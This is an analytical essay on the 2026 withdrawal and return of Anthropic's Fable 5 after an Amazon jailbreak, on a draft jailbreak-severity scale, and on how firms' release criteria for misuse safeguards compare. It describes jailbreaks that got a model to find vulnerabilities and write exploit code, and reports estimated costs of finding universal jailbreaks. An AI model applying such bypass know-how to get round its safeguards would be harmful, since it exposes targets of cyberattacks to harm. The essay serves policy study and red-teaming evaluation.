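On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

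Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 5:21pm, the company received an order applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user by about 10pm. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

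The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not share any details of the threat. The accounts are partly compatible, since Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have taken that as a refusal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the order to Anthropic's failure to immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

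They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. But sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security.

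Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic and the government may have disagreed about severity because they were judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, which other models could produce too. An administration official said other models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, which suggests that the government was worried about what else the jailbreak might produce. The worry is reasonable, but justifying it would require evidence that the method could also extract something more dangerous. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

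Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. This is probably right, since the AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". By that standard, Anthropic's mistake was its response to the jailbreak. Of the two options, only pausing access was feasible in ninety minutes, which is far too short to retrain a classifier.

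### What had to change before the model returned

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter that allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies considered Fable 5 safe to release, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

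Anthropic's main technical change was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

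Officials published no test that Fable 5 had to pass, so it is hard to tell which of these changes satisfied the government. Politics may also have played a part. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Axios credits Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with helping to defuse the dispute. Security leaders had meanwhile published an open letter complaining that the controls took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*).

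The new classifier may have changed little about what a user could obtain with the reported technique. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, this supports its claim that the original finding was minor, but it also makes the classifier weak evidence that Fable 5 became safer.

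Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, the government withdrew a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. The judgement would also fit Anthropic's argument that very good safeguards can still have narrow gaps.

### Four classes of request

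After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of requests that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. Many of these requests are "dual use", meaning they can help both attackers and defenders.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block for now |
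| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

High-risk dual use includes much of the daily work of security professionals. A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network makes the same requests as a criminal attacking it. Anthropic expects to block both until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

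The boundary between high and low risk depends on what other models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic tries to block requests to find it, but once many other models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. This makes sense for flaws that attackers can already find with other models. But it also means less careful developers can widen what Fable 5 is allowed to do by releasing capable models with weak safeguards. A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, would avoid this.

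The classifiers block some low-risk requests because Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin, which blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that only those that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Wording that makes requests look slightly safer to the classifier than they are would let some mildly harmful requests through if there were no margin, but with a wide margin it may unlock only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were of this minor kind. A jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look much safer than it is could still get that request past the classifier.

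Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifiers block harmless requests, though it admits that the new one does so more often during routine coding. It also doesn't report how often they miss harmful requests overall. The 99% figure covers only a technique that the company already knew about and trained against.

Both rates matter. Suppose users make 100,000 cybersecurity requests in a day, and 100 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it catches 98 and wrongly blocks 6%.

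| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small | 10 | 999 |
| Large | 2 | 5,994 |

The larger margin stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 4,995 more harmless ones, or about 620 for each extra harmful request it stops. That is worthwhile if a criminal gang needs one of the eight answers to shut down a hospital, but not if all eight requests come from curious students. The extra blocking also matters less than the count suggests, because people can still get an answer from Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 blocks their request. But outsiders don't have either rate, so they can't judge whether Anthropic chose a sensible margin.

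### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic thought the dispute showed that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Outside testers had a similar complaint. In AI Frontiers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors write that AI companies contest how serious testers' findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

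Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
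- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester keeps secret can get zero.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. In two of Anthropic's examples, reported by SecurityBrief UK, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

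Assessors can use judgement to raise the resulting level but never to lower it. For instance, they could raise the level of a narrow jailbreak that scores low on breadth but reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. The rule stops a company from calculating CJS-3 and then arguing for CJS-1, but the company could still give low scores on the four axes.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

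This is a reasonable way to decide which reports need attention first. It causes problems if the scale becomes a standard for safeguards, because a jailbreak's level can fall without anyone fixing it. Suppose a jailbreak is rated CJS-3 in January because only one company's model can find a certain kind of flaw. By June, three competitors have released models that find it too, and the level drops to CJS-0. This is another example of risk creep, because attackers are better off than in January, yet none of the four companies has a serious jailbreak on its record.

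The scale might have narrowed the June dispute but probably wouldn't have settled it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak added no capability, which makes it CJS-0. The government could have contested that by naming something the jailbreak produced that other models couldn't, and testers could have checked the claim by trying those models. But the draft doesn't establish an independent scorer, and officials worried about what the jailbreak might enable next could have asked for a higher level.

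### Could the scale decide a release?

The scale grades jailbreaks that someone has found, so it can't show by itself that a model's safeguards are sufficient. A model with no known jailbreaks may have excellent safeguards, or nobody may have tried hard to break them.

To use the scale as a release criterion, a company would have to specify how much effort testers must put into finding jailbreaks. For example, it could promise to release a model only after outside specialists have spent 500 hours attacking it and every jailbreak they found at CJS-3 or above has been repaired. It would also need to set the date of the tools used for comparison and let someone else assign the scores. Such a criterion would be falsifiable and would allow for the minor jailbreaks that every model seems to have.

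Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It might also shut the model down in that situation, but the proposal doesn't require this at any level, even CJS-4.

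The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, which covers capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). An industry-wide scale would make reports easier to compare, but each company would still need to decide which ratings should block a release.

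### Which standard applied to Fable 5

Anthropic's safety policy does little to answer this, because its table of capability thresholds has no row for cybersecurity, even though Anthropic considers its own model the best in the world at hacking. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them can be hard to set and evaluate. OpenAI has nevertheless set two thresholds for cybersecurity.

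Anthropic came closest to stating a criterion in the approach it announced at launch and repeated in its June statement. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. To make this possible, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It concluded that these measures made Fable 5's risks "comparable" to those of models already on the market.

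This is a marginal standard that allows for narrow jailbreaks in advance. If Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding is accurate, Fable 5 still met Anthropic's standard on the evening the company shut it down. The model would clearly have failed the standard if an amateur had found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon. But Anthropic gives no figure for "very expensive", and because the standard isn't in the threshold table, the company could change it for the next model without revising that table.

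The government's standard is even less clear. After the withdrawal, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't use it to predict which models the government will object to.

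Amodei had asked for the government to have something like this power, though not in this form. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published two days before the order, quotes him arguing that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". On 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had acted without a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. The complaint is fair, but Congress had not created such a process, and officials who believed the threat was urgent could not reasonably have waited for one.

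### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had delayed some launches. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Models already on sale remain available.

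The same essay announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. That delay is expected to end in January, while the length of the pause on releases depends on the classifiers.

In his explanation, Amodei doesn't specify how much better the classifiers must become. They might need to miss fewer harmful requests, resist jailbreaks for longer, or block fewer harmless requests at the same level of protection. The standard seems higher than the one in Anthropic's policy, where the company plans for classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. In June, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest it had applied, so its current classifiers presumably beat that benchmark easily. It still considers them inadequate for more capable models.

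The words "we believe" suggest that Anthropic itself will decide when the classifiers are ready. The embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September now include METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. They may be able to see the test results, but his announcement of the pause gives them no role in deciding when to end it.

Anthropic deserves credit for pausing when its policy no longer required it to. The pause could put it behind competitors, since Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the same competition will make it tempting to declare the classifiers good enough. If Anthropic resumes releases without publishing its standard, outsiders won't know whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered that standard.

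Amodei wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties that they license. He also wants the government to have the power to block releases that pose an "unacceptable risk", under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The Fable 5 dispute supports his doubt, since Anthropic and the government could not agree whether the same jailbreak was trivial or a threat to national security.

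## The criteria compared, and what would show them unmet

The table compares the main rules. The "Number" column covers only how well safeguards must work, not how dangerous a model must be before a rule applies.

| Rule | What safeguards must achieve | Evidence | Number | Who decides | Outside check | If unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse | Written case on seven criteria | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly review of procedure | Restrict or withdraw the model |
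| Anthropic, 2026 | Match or beat its 2025 protections | Risk Report every three to six months | None | The same two; sometimes also board and Trust | Compulsory only in rare cases | Disclose notable changes |
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" risk of severe harm | Safeguards Report | Internal targets | Chief executive; board can reverse | Optional | No release |
| Google | Cut added risk to "an acceptable level" | Safety case | None | Unnamed governance body | "As needed" | No release |
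| Meta | Cut risk to "moderate" or lower | Refusal tests and skilled attackers | Example: 80% safe answers, 40% under attack | Chief AI Officer or a director | "Where appropriate" | No release |
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | Refuse nearly all restricted questions | Internal question set | Under 1 in 20 answered | Not stated | Optional | Not stated |
| British and American guidance | Meet the developer's own requirement | Red-teaming and other tests | None | Developer | Encouraged in Britain | Nothing |
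| EU Code | Keep risk "acceptable", with a margin | Model Report | None | Company; AI Office can object | Required, with exceptions | Fines, market restrictions |
| California | Meet the company's own framework | Published framework and summaries | None | Company; courts in a dispute | As the company describes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, described "in detail" | The same | None | The same | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
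| White House accord | Nothing specific to misuse yet | Audit of internal controls | None | Company | Hired auditor | Nothing |

Since June 2026, xAI has used an "overall judgment" that the remaining risk is acceptable, which puts it close to Google.

### Criteria that a measurement could refute

xAI's old limit is the easiest to test. If Grok answered 5% or more of the restricted questions, it had missed the limit. Outsiders couldn't run that test because xAI kept the questions to itself, but they could have noticed a miss in a published result. Meta's example marks work in much the same way, except that Meta could call a mark illustrative and choose another.

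OpenAI's internal targets are also measurable, but only an insider would know if a classifier had missed one. Higher success rates for the same attacks against a new classifier than against the original ones would indicate that Anthropic had not met the criterion in its 2026 plan, but outsiders can't make that comparison without Anthropic's help.

Outsiders can measure the strength of safeguards. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one. They estimated that a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field they tested would cost $58 to find, and that a universal jailbreak for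 Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300.

FAR.AI published these results a month after xAI dropped its limit. A success rate of three quarters would have been fifteen times the 5% limit, if that limit covered jailbreaks and FAR.AI's requests were similar to xAI's. Under its new criterion, xAI can still judge the risk acceptable despite this result. Google did not need a safety case for cyberattacks, because it had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical threshold. In both cases, an outsider made a fairly damning measurement, and the company had no published figure to compare it with.

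### Criteria that only another expert could dispute

Most of the criteria depend on words like "robust", "sufficiently" and "acceptable", but some observations would still be strong evidence that a criterion was unmet. Under Anthropic's 2025 standard, one example would be a tester using an ordinary account for three weeks to get help with growing a pathogen, without losing the account. An outsider could try this, but only someone who knows how to grow pathogens could tell whether the answers were good enough to matter.

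It is harder to show that safeguards fail OpenAI's overall criterion, xAI's current one, or the criteria of Google and Meta. A tester would have to show that a jailbreak works and also that the remaining risk, which depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, is too high. The same is true under the British and American guidance if a developer sets itself a vague requirement.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for cyberattacks, which the company's main safety policy lacks. The framework counts a risk as systemic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable "depends on the scale and probability of harm", but the index reports no maximum probability.

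The EU's criterion is somewhat easier to dispute, at least for the AI Office, which receives the company's full argument and can test the facts in it. The public sees a summary at most.

If an attack occurred, a company that had called the risk "low" could still say it had met its criterion, since unlikely things sometimes happen. That reply would be much less convincing if the company had put the chance at 1 in 10,000 per year and the attack came in the first year.

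### Criteria that fail only if someone skips a step

The remaining rules are mostly about procedure. A company breaks California's law if it publishes no framework, or if it makes a material change to the framework without publishing a justification within 30 days. Anyone can check the company's website for the framework and the justification. Anthropic would break its own policy if more than six months passed between Risk Reports, which anyone could also notice. A company would fail to meet the White House accord if it had no outside auditor by 31 December.

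Other skipped steps are harder to detect. Google could release a dangerous model without a safety case, and outsiders might never find out, because Google doesn't promise to publish safety cases. A company that skipped the outside testing that the EU Code requires would have to explain this to the AI Office, but not necessarily to the public.

The breaches that are easiest to see, such as publishing a report two months late, are weak evidence about safeguards. A company's classifiers can be excellent or terrible whether or not it publishes on time.

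California's and New York's laws could do more than this because they also require companies to follow their own frameworks. How easily anyone can show that a company broke this requirement depends on what the company wrote in its framework.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a policy that didn't mention the subject, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

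All the scores were low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%. The table shows the five companies discussed here, with their letter grades for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its 2026 successor. "Risk analysis" covers how a company decides what risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds, and "risk treatment" covers safeguards, security and monitoring.

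| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Index grade, late 2025 | Index grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | D+ | D |

The percentages are dated, because OpenAI is the only one of these five companies that still uses the policy Stelling and colleagues scored. Small differences in score mean little, since some governance scores in the study's text differ from those in its tables by four points. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

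Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%. On risk analysis alone it would score only 28%, which they take as a sign that good methods may not exist yet. But the 28% looks too low, because OpenAI scores that much by itself and several companies beat it on particular criteria. G42, for instance, got 90% for describing how secure its models must be, while OpenAI got 10%.

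For safeguards against misuse, the individual scores are more useful than the totals. Stelling and colleagues score the wording of a threshold separately from any number in it. OpenAI got 75% for wording because it distinguishes robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. Anthropic got 50%, and Meta got 10% because its 2025 policy hadn't defined "moderate" risk. No company got more than 10% for numbers, which is odd because the xAI policy they assessed contained the 1 in 20 limit. Perhaps they counted it as a measure of how dangerous the model was rather than how well the safeguards worked.

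OpenAI's 75% reflects whether its policy describes a process. The study acknowledges that it can't assess whether the process is any good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" under the same policy. Both judgements are reasonable, since OpenAI names the kinds of protection it wants but not how much of each.

No company scored above 25% on showing that its safeguards meet its own thresholds. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Anthropic's 2026 policy would probably score higher on that promise, at least for its required reviews.

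The Future of Life Institute used a looser method. It gave evidence on nine companies to seven experts, who assigned letter grades and decided how to weight the indicators. Safety frameworks received a single grade covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The institute took the indicators for that grade, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, so any agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

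The experts gave a D to the version of xAI's policy that still had a numerical limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, they complained that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment. The complaint is fair, because a numerical limit does little if the company can breach it and carry on.

Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped its promise to pause, the most enforceable one in its framework, even though one reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts liked the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review. The panel had also gained a member, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable, but a single grade for a whole framework can still rise when a company removes such a promise.

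The only available check on whether good ratings go with good safeguards covers just four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores for risk treatment, followed by Google and then xAI. FAR.AI found the same order when it tested their models, with no separation between the top two. The two orders would match this well by chance one time in twelve. A plausible explanation is that companies that care about misuse both write more about it and spend more on preventing it.

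### What companies say in reply

Mistral AI, which got an F from the institute, objected that the index penalises open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argues that businesses using its models can add whatever controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in secret what is safe for everyone. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share its concerns.

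The point about secrecy is sound and applies to most of the criteria compared here. The point about adding controls doesn't help much with misuse, because someone who downloads a model to make a weapon won't add them.

Microsoft's policy, in a passage quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Stelling and colleagues think flexible wording may suit a policy that a company uses to learn how to manage risk, but not one that outsiders are supposed to hold it to. The second purpose matters more now that California can fine companies for breaking their policies.

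### Numerical targets for harm

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Their example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies does this. OpenAI quantifies severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high.

Regulators in other dangerous industries do set such numbers. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, a failure that would cause a catastrophic crash should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. These examples raise the question of why regulators could not set a similar limit for a chatbot that knows virology.

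The usual argument against setting a numerical target is that AI misuse has no accident record to estimate from. Anthropic made this argument when it declined to set one for Claude Opus 4. The argument isn't very strong on its own, because a new airliner has no accident record either. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of flight without that failure.

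Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of a system's parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works because a fault in one part doesn't make the other more likely to fail. But an attacker who gets past one safeguard will look for weaknesses in the next, and after finding a jailbreak can use it again and tell other people. So the better objection is that misuse has no stable failure rates to put into the calculation.

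Nuclear regulators faced the same difficulty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals left out sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. For deliberate attacks, it instead describes the kind of attackers a plant must be able to repel and tests the guards with mock assaults. The nuclear comparison therefore supports numerical targets for accidents, but for misuse it suggests something more like red-teaming against a specified attacker.

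A target for harm would also be hard to test after release. Suppose a company claims that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per year, when it is really 1 in 100. There would still be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and the company would seem to have been right.

Published estimates of harm are still useful because critics can challenge the assumptions behind them. But it would be a mistake to treat the final figure as a measured rate, like the failure rate of a pump.

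### Numerical targets for safeguards

A middle course is to set numerical thresholds for the safeguards without quantifying the harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company could also promise that no universal jailbreak will cost less than a certain amount to find, or that a specified team of attackers will fail to find one in a specified number of hours. Testers can check all of these before release without estimating how many terrorists there are.

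The main objection is that the number would be arbitrary. Without an estimate of harm, a company can't show that $10,000 is enough, or that $100,000 is. But it can show what is achievable. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested resisted attacks beyond an estimated cost of $14,000, so a leading developer could evidently meet a minimum of $10,000.

FAR.AI uses this reasoning in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a model should withstand, based only on defences that other developers already use. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors have learned to stop, though one that passes may still be unsafe. This seems a sensible way to use a somewhat arbitrary number.

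Companies might also train their safeguards against the test, and FAR.AI held some of its attacks back. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who has its tools but little expertise, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A fixed sum would need regular updates as attack tools improve, and someone other than the company should probably make them.

Targets for safeguards look like the best available option for misuse. Unlike a standard such as "acceptable", a target can be visibly missed, and this happens before anyone gets hurt. A company could still publish its estimate of harm to explain why it chose the target, and change the target if the estimate proved wrong.

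### When competitors are laxer

Several companies allow themselves to accept weaker safeguards if a competitor's are worse. This exception can undermine even a good numerical target. Suppose a company promises that no universal jailbreak will cost less than $10,000 to find, unless a similar model is already available with weaker protection, and a tester finds one for $500. To prove that the company broke its promise, the tester must also show that no such model exists, or that the competitor's model is less useful to an attacker.

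The clauses differ mainly in how much a company must do before relying on them:

- **OpenAI** must meet several conditions, including a public announcement of the change. When OpenAI adopted this clause, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".
- **Anthropic's 2025 policy** required it to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. Its 2026 policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report in which the argument plays a major role.
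- **Google** can count a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to consider its own added risk low, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0 of its framework, so this is a fairly recent loosening.

Meta's criterion for release has no equivalent exception, but its definition of a Critical model depends partly on whether the model could "uniquely enable" an attack. A model could stop meeting that condition as soon as a competitor releases a comparable one.

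OpenAI's criterion remains testable mainly because of the company's duty to announce. If outsiders found that its safeguards had become much weaker without an announcement, they would have evidence of either a broken promise or a failure OpenAI hadn't noticed. This test still has a gap, because OpenAI may also consider competitors' models in an ordinary release decision without invoking the clause. Outsiders who found weak safeguards at Google couldn't tell whether the company had missed its standard or had quietly decided that a competitor's model made the weakness acceptable.

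The Future of Life Institute warns that such clauses encourage a race to the bottom. The companies reply that a careful developer achieves little by holding back a model when the public can already use a worse-protected one. This can be true for a single release, but the same argument could justify weak safeguards. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $58, so a competitor could argue that releasing a similarly capable model with safeguards that cost $100 to defeat adds no risk.

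California's law handles comparisons with other AI models better than the company policies do, because it doesn't let a developer dismiss a risk on the grounds that a comparable model gives the same help. A company policy could adopt the same rule, and then a tester would only have to examine that company's safeguards.
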